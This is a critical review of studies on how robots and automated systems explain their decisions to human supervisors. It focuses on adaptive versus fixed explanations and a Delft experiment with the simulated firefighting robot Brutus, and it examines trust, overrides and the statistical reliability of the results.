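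These results warrant caution because participants only read about the robots and did not supervise any. Winikoff also excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks because their answers to two sets of trust questions were inconsistent. This may have removed careless answers, but it is a large share to exclude based on answers about trust, which the study was measuring.

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) also found that more explanation was not better, this time with a real robot. Their robot guide dog led 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted but wore eye masks. A language model wrote the robot's spoken comments, each at most eight words long. In the first condition, the robot mentioned only obstacles, every three seconds. In the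 second, it also mentioned its planned route, at the same interval. In the third, it mentioned both every two seconds and used a longer stretch of camera images.

Explanations of obstacles and route every three seconds received the best ratings. Satisfaction with them averaged 3.74 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.26 for more frequent explanations. Explanations of obstacles alone averaged 3.30, but their difference from the top-rated explanations was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was 3.81 with explanations every three seconds and 3.49 with more frequent ones, a difference that was also not significant after correction. Because the robot always explained something, the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a silent robot less.

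Satisfaction and trust were also strongly correlated (0.95). Good explanations may build trust, but people who like a robot may also rate everything about it highly. Both blind or visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Yet the robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, so a confident tone can evidently raise trust even when what the robot says is wrong. These two participants did not share the sighted participants' complaint that the frequent comments were too much, a small sign that people need different amounts of detail.

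### Displays that show the reasoning

Other researchers show the system's reasoning on a screen to people who oversee automated vehicles, ships or aircraft. They call a display more transparent when it shows more of the system's goals, reasons and predictions, so "transparency" in this field includes explanation.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues in which people managing uncrewed vehicles used automated advice more accurately when the display was more transparent. They also trusted the system more, and they did not take longer or report a higher workload. But later experiments on similar tasks found that transparent displays can make people more likely to agree with the system, whether it is right or wrong. In one of them, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people rejected less of the wrong advice when the display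 was more transparent.

In the 2024 study, 131 students each completed 200 short missions. In each mission, they chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, they saw how much weight the system gave each vehicle capability. For the other half, they also saw how it had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered.

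People accepted more of the right advice with the fuller display, a medium effect (*d* = 0.57 to 0.70). They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the system more. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

This pattern can raise overall accuracy without helping people catch mistakes. Suppose people accept 80% of right advice and reject 60% of wrong advice. If 75% of the advice is right, they decide correctly in 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 75% of cases. If a better display leads them to accept 88% of the right advice and changes nothing else, they decide correctly in 81% of cases. But they still reject only 60% of the wrong advice, so the display doesn't help a supervisor whose main job is to stop the robot's errors.

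The fuller display did contain the clues people needed. When the system had overlooked a condition, the symbol for that condition was missing from a graph, and when it had miscalculated, the number was wrong. But people had only 25 seconds to decide, and some correct advice contained similar errors that didn't affect the recommendation, so they had to find an error and then work out whether it mattered. In the game by Wang and colleagues, the robot told people directly that it was less sure, or that it had overheard something hostile.

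Confidence levels worked well in that game but made no overall difference to the students. Half of them saw whether the system was "highly" confident, which meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. Even advice that is 60% likely to be right is better than the only alternative, so someone with nothing else to go on should accept all of it. They would then be right 75% of the time, the same as without the confidence levels. The students rejected more of the low-confidence advice, so they caught more errors but also rejected more correct advice.

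Confidence information helps when it changes which decision is best. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did better to reject it. In the reconnaissance game, even moderate doubt was useful, because a minute spent on protective gear was a much smaller loss than dying and starting again.

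Two more experiments suggest that the benefit of transparency depends on the task and the person. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that extra information improved performance only when the display also recommended a decision. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found gains only among people with better control of their attention.

Explanations also have mixed effects on professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) showed 34 ship navigators 16 traffic situations that an autonomous collision-avoidance system was handling. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, and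 it kept busy traffic from impairing their comprehension of the system's reasoning. But they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. That delay may be a problem when a navigator has ten seconds to act rather than ten minutes.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous cockpit tasks, some of which automation took over at busy moments. A panel showing the automation's state and reasons did not significantly change the aviators' trust. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and made multitasking less efficient, but their averages show more efficient multitasking in the two conditions with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than in the two without it (0.62 and 0.64). The aviators rated their workload almost the same in all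 four conditions. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether explanations overload people.

### What the reviews find

Reviews of this research disagree about whether transparency improves performance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without added time or workload. They include a meta-analysis, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, and a systematic review of 17 articles in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. However, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

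There may still be an average benefit that an analysis of only ten studies failed to detect. An average can also hide opposite effects. In the reconnaissance game, players with the same faulty robot improved a lot or not at all, depending on whether the explanation included the microphone. Combining the two results would suggest a moderate benefit that neither group had.

Explanations raise trust more often than any other outcome, though they did not raise it in Winikoff's scenarios or in the aviators' cockpit. Understanding usually improves too, but many studies measure it only by asking people whether they understand. In the game by Wang and colleagues, people who heard a confidence percentage felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the percentage did not explain how. The navigators' improved situation awareness is better evidence that explanations can inform people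 as well as reassure them.

The evidence on correct overrides is the weakest. Results from the reconnaissance game suggest a clear improvement, the uncrewed-vehicle experiment found no improvement, and Bhaskara and colleagues found that people became worse at rejecting wrong advice. In many of the other experiments, people could not override anything.

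## Why might adapted explanations do better than fixed ones, or worse?

Explanations may have mixed effects on supervision because a message that informs one person can bore another, or distract the same person at a different moment. If so, adapting explanations to the person and the moment should work better than keeping them fixed. Several arguments support this prediction, but some of their premises have much more evidence behind them than others.

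### People know different things

An explanation that teaches a novice something may contain nothing new for an expert. Torrey and colleagues (2006) tested this with a robot chef that talked to people about cooking tools, either naming a tool or explaining it in detail. In their first experiment, detailed explanations improved the exchange of information with novices but made no difference to experts. Their second experiment added incentives for speed and accuracy. Detail helped novices again, and experts now found the robot more effective, more authoritative and less patronising when it used only the names.

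The first experiment alone suggests that the robot could have given everyone the detailed version without losing anything. The second experiment is better evidence for adapting, because no single style suited both groups. But for experts, only their opinion of the robot improved, and the task was to exchange information, not to catch a robot's mistakes.

Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, studied a robot's written requests for help. They gave the same request to people who had certain information about the task and people who lacked it. In one task, people had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak", but only some people saw labels on the parts.

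| Wording of the request | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible description | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible description only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

People without labels almost never succeeded with names alone, so knowledge clearly matters. But adding a description helped them greatly and did no apparent harm to people with labels. A fixed message containing both would have captured much of the benefit of adapting. (The writers chose their own wording, so the fuller requests may have been better in other ways too.)

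A message meant for everyone can still be a poor compromise. Ekpo and colleagues also compared two automatic methods of choosing one existing request for each of eight game layouts. One method chose requests for the task information they contained, and these succeeded on average 87.5% of the time with informed listeners and 25% with uninformed ones. The other used a model of listeners in general, and its requests succeeded on average 62.5% of the time with both groups. These rates are very rough because each method chose only eight requests, but they illustrate how a fixed message could help novices at the expense of experts.

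In a master's thesis, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) tested the premise in a task closer to supervision. Each of 42 people completed two simulated search-and-rescue missions with a software teammate. In one, the teammate reported only what it had found and what it suggested doing. In the other, it also explained whether it could do the job alone, how many seconds working together would save or waste, and what it would do next. Zhou divided the participants into 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts, based on how often they played video games and how well they did in a practice round.

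If beginners and experts need different amounts of information, the effect of the extra detail should depend on expertise. Zhou found no significant sign of this for workload, team score, explanation satisfaction or trust, though trust came closest (*p* = 0.084). This is weak evidence against the premise, because groups of 12 to 16 are too small to reveal a modest difference, and someone can be good at video games without knowing anything about robots. The teammate also had no built-in faults or uncertainty, so the extra detail gave people little reason to reject its suggestions.

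The preferences Zhou reports don't help either. By group, 71% of beginners preferred less information, while 50% of intermediate players and 58% of experts preferred more. That would mean 15 people preferred more information, but the thesis gives an overall figure of one in six, or 7 people, so the figures can't all be right. Of the 28 people who gave a reason for their preference, 12 gave one unrelated to the explanations, such as the robot moving faster.

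A study of a tutoring program gives better evidence that people respond differently to explanations. Conati, Verbert and colleagues describe it in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*. The program gave students hints, and some students could also see why they had received them. Strong readers found the hints less confusing with these explanations than without them, while weaker readers found the hints more confusing. Students low in conscientiousness learned more with the explanations, and highly conscientious students learned less.

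Adaptive explanations depend on this sort of reversal. However, the study compared explanations with no explanations, not two kinds of explanation. It also tested 11 traits, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

### Some moments need more explanation than others

The same person may need an explanation for one action and not for the next. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a household robot that did unexpected things. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher. It leaves the cups on the table and goes to open the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full. Participants rated their surprise at each action from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

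Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). So if half of people want an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77% will want one at the next level. The interval is probably too narrow, because most people gave several responses, which are unlikely to be independent.

Wang, Calandra and Klös turned this finding into a rule for deciding when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user would expect to come next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains that action and then adds it to the list. The robot can keep a separate list for each user.

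The survey shows when people want explanations, which is not necessarily when explanations would improve their supervision. How surprising an action is poorly indicates whether it is a mistake. For example, Brutus, the simulated firefighting robot, might send firefighters in just as it did last time, although the building is now close to collapse. Because the action looks familiar, a robot that explained only surprising actions would give no explanation when the supervisor most needed one.

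### Correcting the supervisor's picture

A more ambitious idea is to explain only what the supervisor has wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) note that a robot and a person may have different models of the same situation, including its layout, the robot's goals and what the robot can do, so a good plan can look bad to the person. In model reconciliation, the robot corrects the person's model until the robot's plan looks like the best one available.

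Let *H* be the person's model, *π* the robot's plan and *E* a set of corrections. *E* is a complete explanation if

cost of *π* in (*H* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*H* + *E*)

and a minimal explanation is the smallest *E* for which this is true.

Suppose a robot has to cross a damaged building. The supervisor's old map shows corridor A as open and taking 5 minutes, corridor B as blocked, and corridor C as open and taking 12 minutes. In fact rubble now blocks A and C, while B is passable and takes 8 minutes. The robot chooses B, and it could explain its choice in three ways:

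- **All differences:** A and C are blocked, and B is open.
- **Minimal:** A is blocked, and B is open. The supervisor doesn't need to know about C, which would be slower anyway.
- **Plan only:** B is open. The supervisor can now see that the plan will work, but still thinks A would be quicker.

A supervisor who already knows about the rubble in A needs to hear only about B, so the minimal explanation adapts to the person by definition. Explanations can also get shorter over time, since the robot need not repeat corrections that the supervisor has accepted. But when a robot explains many plans, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a correction that justifies one plan can make an earlier plan look wrong.

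The idea was tested in a mock search-and-rescue task. First, 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map to justify 12 plans. When asked to show that each plan was correct and the best available, they mostly marked every difference. When also asked to use as little information as possible, they mostly gave minimal explanations.

In a second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best one or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a right answer, lost up to 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They were also told that approving an impossible plan would lose them many more points, but none of the plans was impossible. People who asked for explanations usually judged the plans correctly. Players asked less often when the plan already made sense on their own map, but they still asked about a third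 of the time.

So people can understand and use corrections of this kind. The experiment did not test whether tailored corrections work better than a fixed explanation, because no commander received an explanation that ignored what was on their map. It also left out the hardest part of the job, since the robot knew exactly what was on the commander's map, while a real robot would have to guess what its supervisor believes.

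Model reconciliation corrects only the person's beliefs, which is a deeper problem for supervision. If the robot's model wrongly shows rubble blocking corridor A, even a perfect explanation will pass that mistake on to the supervisor. Yet supervisors are useful partly because they may have information the robot lacks.

### Reading takes time

Even a useful explanation takes time away from the rest of the job. Suppose a robot gives 20 explanations during a 900-second task. If each takes 12 seconds to read, the supervisor spends 240 seconds reading, or 27% of the task. Shorter explanations that take 4 seconds each would cut this to 80 seconds, or 9%.

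Shortening explanations helps only if the time saved lets the supervisor correct more errors than the missing detail would have prevented. Suppose the supervisor corrects one more of the robot's errors for every 80 seconds of extra attention. The 160 seconds saved would then let the supervisor correct two more errors, so shortening helps if the missing detail would have prevented fewer than two errors in the 20 decisions. This assumes all errors are equally serious. Catching two bad choices about which fire to put out first would hardly make up for missing one that sends a firefighter into a collapsing room.

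Fixed short explanations would save the same 160 seconds, so the time saved doesn't by itself justify adapting. But a robot that adapts its explanations can save most of that time and still provide the detail once. If the 20 decisions consist of four kinds that each come up five times, the robot could explain each kind fully the first time and briefly after that. Reading would take 4 × 12 + 16 × 4 = 112 seconds, only 32 more than with short explanations throughout.

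These savings may be smaller in practice because people also get faster at reading a fixed message. By the tenth time, a supervisor knows where to find the sensitivity score and can skip the rest. The longer explanations in Zhou's experiment contained about twice as many pieces of information but had no detectable effect on workload or team score.

### How adapting could backfire

The oldest objection to adaptive systems is that they are hard to predict. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested how much this matters in software that changes its interface to suit the user. Making the changes more predictable or more accurate greatly improved satisfaction, but accuracy mattered more for performance. If this carries over to robots, supervisors may dislike unpredictable explanations but still work well with them, as long as the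 robot adapts them correctly.

Explanations may be harder to adapt well than menus and buttons, though, because supervisors use them to judge the robot. When Brutus sends a shorter message than usual, the supervisor may assume the decision is safe, when the message is shorter only because the same kind of decision has come up before. A fixed format avoids this confusion and makes it easier to compare one decision with the last.

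A robot can also adapt incorrectly because its user model is wrong. Conati and colleagues report preliminary results in which software predicted students' reading proficiency with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds of eye tracking, and their conscientiousness with 85% accuracy after about two minutes of logged actions. Suppose that 70% of supervisors do better with full explanations and 30% with short ones, and that the wrong kind harms both groups equally. A robot with a 68% accurate user model would give the right kind to 68% of supervisors, while a robot that always explains fully would give it to 70% without a user model. In simple cases like this, adapting does better only if the model's accuracy is higher than the share of people whom the best fixed explanation suits.

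A robot can correctly estimate that someone is struggling and still adapt its explanations in the wrong way. In the 2023 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, performance suffered when weak performers got longer explanations.

A robot that counts its past explanations does not have to estimate anything about the person, but this approach works only if repetition produces understanding. Wang, Calandra and Klös propose an extreme version, in which the robot treats an action as expected after explaining it once. If the supervisor misunderstood or was looking at another part of the screen, the robot will not explain the action again in the same circumstances. A robot with fixed explanations would repeat the explanation each time, giving the supervisor another chance to understand it.

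The most serious objection is that a short explanation may omit the clue that reveals an error. In the reconnaissance game by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, the faulty robot's sensor readings improved people's decisions only when those readings included the microphone's. The microphone adds nothing on most visits to a building, so its reading seems natural to cut. But a robot that hasn't detected its own camera's fault can't identify the visits when the microphone matters. A robot that shortens its messages as they repeat also removes detail late in the task, when a supervisor who has seen many good decisions may be paying the least attention.

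### What an experiment should find

The two positions make different predictions, most of which researchers can test with the measures of reliance and trust described earlier.

| | If adapting helps | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Best form of explanation | Differs between people or moments in ways the robot can detect | Much the same for everyone, or the robot can't detect the differences |
| Errors caught, compared with the best fixed form | More, or as many in less time | No more, and fewer when short messages omit the clue |
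| Trust | Closer to what the robot deserves | Unchanged, or higher whether or not the robot deserves it |
| Effect of time pressure | Makes adaptive explanations more useful | Makes a short fixed explanation just as useful |
| Effect of a less accurate user model | Reduces the benefit | Makes adaptive explanations worse than fixed ones |

The timing of the robot's mistakes also matters. A robot that shortens its explanations as they repeat starts out like one that always explains fully, so any difference in supervision should appear only later in the task. If the robot makes all its mistakes early, the experiment can't show whether supervisors miss more errors when the explanations are shorter.

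## What happened when a firefighting robot shortened its explanations with repetition?

In Ibanez's experiment, 20 people supervised a version of Brutus, the simulated firefighting robot, that shortened its explanations as the same kinds of decision came up again. Another 20 supervised a version that always gave the full explanation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted Brutus, how satisfied they were with its explanations or how often they overrode it.

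### The building and the decisions

The burning building has 14 offices with 11 injured people inside, and the supervisor and Brutus have 15 minutes to get everyone to a safe zone. *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024), a thesis on the same robot, reports that victims and fires appear on the supervisor's map only after Brutus has searched the office they are in. Six readings appear above the chat panel: the minutes left before the building may collapse, the temperature compared with a safety threshold, the number of victims, the speed of the smoke, whether the team has found the source of the fire, and how far the victim is from it.

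Brutus uses some of these readings to predict the moral sensitivity of each decision, and hands the decision to the supervisor if the score exceeds 4.1. Ibanez doesn't print the formulas. However, Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, lists the readings that Brutus used for each score, and they match the formulas that Verhagen and colleagues published in 2025. (Ibanez's own list of inputs is different and includes urgency and the number of firefighters.) If Brutus used the published formulas, it divided the decisions roughly like this:

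| Decision | Readings used | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or switch deployment | Victims, time to collapse, source found or not | The supervisor, whenever there are several victims (score above 5) |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | Victims, smoke speed, source found or not | With one victim and fast smoke, the supervisor if the source is unknown (4.24) and Brutus if it is known (2.51) |
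| Send firefighters to find the source | Victims, time to collapse, temperature | With several victims, 120 minutes left and a temperature near the threshold, the supervisor (4.44) |
| Send firefighters to rescue a victim | Time to collapse, temperature, distance from source | Brutus, until at most 47 minutes remain; after that it depends on the other readings |

Each minute in the table is a simulated minute, which lasts six seconds. The building starts 150 simulated minutes from collapse. For about the first ten minutes of real time, Brutus would decide for itself whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone, because the score for this decision is low while the building is far from collapse. A supervisor who thought the decision too serious for a robot would have to take it back from Brutus.

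### How the messages shrank

The adaptive version of Brutus changed its wording when the count of earlier decisions of the same kind reached 1, 2, 4 and 6. For the deployment decision, the five wordings were as follows, counting each number that Brutus filled in as one word:

| Earlier occurrences | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | In full sentences: how long the deployment has lasted, the two options, the score and why it makes this the supervisor's decision, the lack of a time limit, the option to hand the decision back, and an introduction to the chart |
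| 1 | 54 | The same information, slightly condensed |
| 2 | 25 | Short phrases, without the threshold |
| 4 | 24 | The threshold returns, but the time since deployment disappears |
| 6 | 17 | The options, the score, a reminder to take time or delegate, and a one-word label for the chart |

The chart shrank too, while the fixed version of Brutus sent the 67-word message and the full chart every time.

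Most of the shortening happened early. The message lost 50 words in total, 42 of them by the third occurrence. Ibanez's poster, *Influence of Gradually Abstracting Adaptive Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Robots*, gives an even shorter final version without the reminder about delegating.

Ibanez's examples all come from decisions that Brutus hands over to the supervisor. The messages about decisions Brutus keeps matter more for overrides, because supervisors learn from them that there is a decision to take back. In Pandeva's examples of these messages, Brutus explains that the score is below its threshold and adds that the supervisor can take over. If the adaptive version shortened or dropped that reminder, its supervisors may have overridden it less often simply because they got less prompting.

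Ibanez also describes the trigger for the changes inconsistently. In some passages, Ibanez says the explanations adapt to the supervisor's "cognitive sensitivity" or to the level of collaboration, but the thesis includes no measure of either. In the table of wordings, the explanations depend only on the number of repetitions.

Because Brutus counted messages and didn't measure understanding, its explanations got shorter on the same schedule for everyone in the adaptive group, although ten of the 40 participants had no gaming experience and ten had a lot. Brutus also counted each kind of decision separately, which can make it explain too much. A supervisor who has already studied ten charts still gets the full introduction the first time a decision about finding the fire's source comes up.

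Ibanez contrasts the study's result with the robot chef experiments by Torrey and colleagues, and suggests that the firefighting participants may have been too alike to benefit. The difference in method seems at least as important, since Torrey and colleagues compared novices with experts, while Brutus shortened its explanations on the assumption that its supervisors were learning, without checking whether they were.

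### Did anyone see the shortest messages?

Ibanez doesn't report how often each kind of decision recurred, so it is unclear whether supervisors reached the later wordings. Pietroianu's thesis, which appears to use the same baseline group, allows a rough estimate of the number of decisions in a session. The highest number of interventions by one person in that group was 3, and the highest disagreement rate was 0.23. If both figures belong to the same person, that person's session contained about 13 decisions (3 / 0.23).

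In Verhagen and colleagues' version of the task, the deployment decision came up four times and the decision about finding the source once. If the same was true for Ibanez, about eight decisions were left for the other two kinds of decision. A supervisor would see the fourth wording only if one kind came up at least five times, and the fifth only if it came up at least seven times. If the eight decisions split evenly, no supervisor would see the fourth wording.

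We can also estimate how much reading the adaptive version saved. We assume that three kinds of decision came up four times each and a fourth came up once, that all four kinds had messages of similar length, and that Brutus kept using one wording until the count reached the next step. The fixed version would send 13 × 67 = 871 words. The adaptive version would send 67 + 54 + 25 + 25 = 171 words for each kind that came up four times and 67 for the other, or 580 in total. At 240 words a minute, the 291 words saved would take about 73 seconds to read, in a 15-minute task.

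Even this is probably an overestimate, since people skim familiar messages. Reading also may not have been what slowed supervisors down. In Wu (2024), *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, another thesis on Brutus, some participants complained that messages arrived too slowly.

### What the two groups did and thought

The 40 participants were university students, and 35 of them were 23 or younger. After a tutorial, each supervised one version of Brutus and then filled in the questionnaires on trust and explanation satisfaction. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *p* is below 0.05.

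| Measure | Fixed | Adaptive | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | 5.38 (0.76) | 5.53 (0.79) | 0.68 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.32 (1.70) | 5.73 (0.85) | 0.75 |
| Explanation satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.89 (0.56) | 3.82 (0.70) | 0.73 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.06 (0.09) | 0.029 (0.058) | 0.25 |

Ibanez concludes that the type of explanation had no notable effect on these measures, but a study with 20 people per group is too small to establish that.

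The adaptive group's disagreement rate was half the baseline group's, but both rates were very low. According to Pietroianu, the 20 supervisors in the baseline group intervened 0.8 times each on average, or 16 times in total, and the median supervisor never intervened. If the adaptive group faced a similar number of decisions, its 20 supervisors intervened about seven times in total, so a few people could easily have produced the difference.

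It's also unclear whether fewer interventions were better. By Verhagen and colleagues' yardstick of 4.2, taking a decision back from Brutus was never necessary and handing one to it was almost always a mistake, so the adaptive group supervised slightly better. But its members would also have intervened less if they had stopped paying attention, and Ibanez's measurements can't rule that out.

Moral trust has the largest difference between the two trust scores but also the highest *p*-value, partly because Ibanez used a test that compares the order of the scores rather than their averages. A few very low scores can pull down an average without much effect on the order, and moral trust varied widely in the fixed group.

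Ibanez also seems to have left out one participant's score. Pietroianu reports average moral trust of 5.05 in the baseline group, with a lowest score of 0. Without that score, the other 19 average 5.05 × 20 / 19 = 5.32, which is Ibanez's figure. The reported *p*-value also fits a comparison of 19 people with 20. That participant may have ticked "does not fit" for every moral item, in which case Ibanez was right to leave the score out. Including it would widen the difference from 0.41 to 0.68, but *p* would still be about 0.56.

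Participants may also not have been assigned to groups at random. Ibanez says they were, but Pietroianu reports that the baseline data were collected first because other studies were going to use them. The two theses report the same baseline averages for capacity trust, satisfaction and disagreement, so they probably share a baseline group, which would mean that Ibanez's adaptive group took part later. If different kinds of people volunteered later, that could have affected the comparison. Ibanez found no significant differences between the groups in age, gender, education, gaming experience, attitudes to risk, trust in technology or utilitarian beliefs.

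### Why was there no clear difference?

One of Ibanez's explanations is that the full messages were already good, so making them adaptive could add little. Supervisors rated them well, but an average of 3.89 out of 5 leaves room for improvement. A stronger version of this explanation is that shortening a good message should mainly save effort, not make the message more satisfying. Ibanez shortened the messages to reduce mental load, but the study didn't measure workload, reading time or situation awareness. According to Pietroianu, the software also logged the share of victims rescued, which Ibanez doesn't report. The adaptive messages could therefore have reduced mental load without affecting the reported results.

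Ibanez also suggests that a plainer fixed message, without the chart, might have revealed a difference. Verhagen and colleagues later compared messages with and without such a chart in their experiment with 72 people. They found no significant effect of explanation type on either kind of trust, and people intervened about equally often either way. So removing the chart from the baseline would probably not have changed Ibanez's findings on trust or overrides, though it might have changed satisfaction, which Verhagen and colleagues didn't measure.

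Another suggestion is that the participants were too similar, but similar participants usually make an effect that everyone shares easier to detect. Their similarity could explain the result if shortening mainly helps people missing from the sample, such as professional firefighters, who already know what a defensive deployment is. The participants also varied considerably in gaming experience, which could affect how quickly they learned a task like this one.

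Ibanez's suggestion that the measures were not sensitive enough is more convincing for overrides than for trust. At least half of the baseline group never intervened, so shorter messages could hardly have reduced the disagreement rate. Ibanez proposes trying higher or lower thresholds, and with a higher one the robot would make decisions that supervisors ought to take back. The trust questionnaire can detect differences in this kind of task, since Verhagen and colleagues found significantly higher moral trust in a robot with a threshold of 3.5 than in one with 5.0. But each of their participants supervised both robots, which makes differences easier to detect, and the robots behaved very differently.

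Supervisors may also not have noticed that the messages got shorter, and Ibanez doesn't report asking them. In the experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, one robot handed over 71% of its decisions and the other 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed the difference. People who miss a difference that large may well pay little attention to the wording of a message.

The best-supported explanation is that the robot's behaviour influenced trust more than its explanations did. In both groups, Brutus searched the nearest unexplored office, rescued people and followed the same rules. Verhagen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their robots. They interviewed 22 participants, and those who had not intervened mostly said they trusted the robot and found it competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanations they had received. Ibanez's data can't confirm this, because Brutus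 behaved the same way for everyone.

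## Did other explanations change how people supervised the same robot?

In 2024, four other students at Delft tested different explanations with Brutus, each in a study of 40 people with the same measures of trust, explanation satisfaction and disagreement. Verhagen and colleagues then ran a larger experiment that varied both the explanations and how many decisions the robot assigned to itself. The robot had no rule for changing its explanations in any of these studies, so none of the explanations was adaptive. But the studies do test whether supervisors respond to explanations at all, which adaptation depends on. The evidence that any of the explanations raised trust is weak, but people took back more decisions when the robot described what might go wrong.

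### Four alternatives to the standard message

All four students compared their version with the full message and chart that Ibanez also used as a baseline. Negrilă (2024), in *The influence of on-demand explanations on human trust*, hid the chart until the supervisor pressed a button labelled "Extra info". This let supervisors choose how much explanation to see, without Brutus needing a user model. Negrilă found no significant differences in trust, satisfaction or disagreement. According to Negrilă's poster, trust correlated little with how often people asked for the chart, and their backgrounds didn't affect how often they asked.

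So hiding the chart did no detectable harm, possibly because many supervisors could manage without it. Verhagen's dissertation describes a real search robot that also let its users choose which information to see. Of the four people who operated it in person, two said they hardly used its chart, and one of those two would have preferred to choose the information once, before starting. The dissertation leaves comparing explanations that users choose with ones that the robot adapts to future work. A button has an obvious weakness for supervision, because people have to suspect a problem before they press it.

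Wu kept the chart and added a contrastive explanation. To produce it, Brutus looked for a combination of changed readings that would move the sensitivity score across its threshold of 4.1. In the earlier example, the decision to send in a firefighter scored 4.47, so Brutus handed it over. If the victim had been close to the source of the fire instead of far from it, the score would have been 3.99 and Brutus would have made the decision itself. The contrastive explanation could therefore show the shorter distance, but it would not show whether Brutus would then have sent the firefighter in.

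Pietroianu replaced the chart with text that contained the same information, to test the format alone.

Pandeva used general rules about who decides, apparently in place of the chart. To write them, Pandeva put many combinations of readings into the sensitivity formulas and counted how often the score was above 4.1. According to one rule, the decision to rescue a critically injured victim scores above 4.1 in 30.77% of cases when the victim is far from the source and the temperature is above the safety threshold.

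That figure could seriously mislead a supervisor, because it gives equal weight to all times, including those when the temperature may never be so high. In the version of the task by Verhagen and colleagues, the temperature passes the safety threshold only when 50 simulated minutes remain. Under the published formula, the score for a distant source exceeds 4.1 once fewer than (6.47 − 4.1) / 0.050 = 47.4 minutes remain. If Pandeva's task followed the same schedule, the score would be above 4.1 for 90% to 95% of the time the rule applied, depending on whether the team later brought the temperature down.

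The table gives the averages and *p*-values that the students reported, with standard deviations in brackets. Pietroianu ran no significance tests on these outcomes, and Pandeva reported tests without averages.

| Explanation | Capacity trust (0 to 7) | Moral trust (0 to 7) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full message with chart (baseline) | 5.38 (0.76) | 5.05 (2.04) | 3.89 (0.56) | 0.06 (0.09) |
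| Chart plus contrastive explanation (Wu) | 5.82 (0.67), *p* = 0.029 | 5.39 (0.66), *p* = 0.55 | 3.59 (0.40), *p* = 0.97 | 0.016 (0.04), *p* = 0.092 |
| Text instead of chart (Pietroianu) | 5.89 (0.64) | 5.73 (1.13) | 4.08 (0.73) | 0.08 (0.10) |
| General rules (Pandeva) | *p* = 0.42 | *p* = 0.32 | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.33 |

Pandeva's test statistics show the direction of the differences. If we pair every supervisor who received general rules with every supervisor in the other group, the one who received general rules had higher capacity trust in about 58% of the 400 pairs, counting ties as half. We would expect 50% if the groups did not differ.

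### The same 20 people

The table has one baseline row because Wu, Ibanez and Pietroianu have the same baseline averages for capacity trust, satisfaction and disagreement.

The participants in the baseline groups match too. Wu and Pietroianu report the same baseline averages for attitudes to risk (3.62), trust in technology (3.80) and utilitarian beliefs (2.89). Their standard deviations differ slightly, as they would if one student had divided by 20 and the other by 19. Pandeva's baseline group has the same mix of gaming experience as Pietroianu's: five people with none, two with a little, four with a moderate amount, three with a considerable amount and six with a lot.

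These theses therefore almost certainly share one baseline group, although none states this plainly. Pietroianu comes closest, mentioning other studies that use the baseline data. Pandeva labels the two groups "condition 1" and "condition 4", as if they belonged to a larger experiment. Wu writes that participants were randomly assigned to one of two versions, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline group that had already taken part. These three theses and Ibanez's study probably involved about 100 people in total, not 160. Negrilă may have used the same baseline group.

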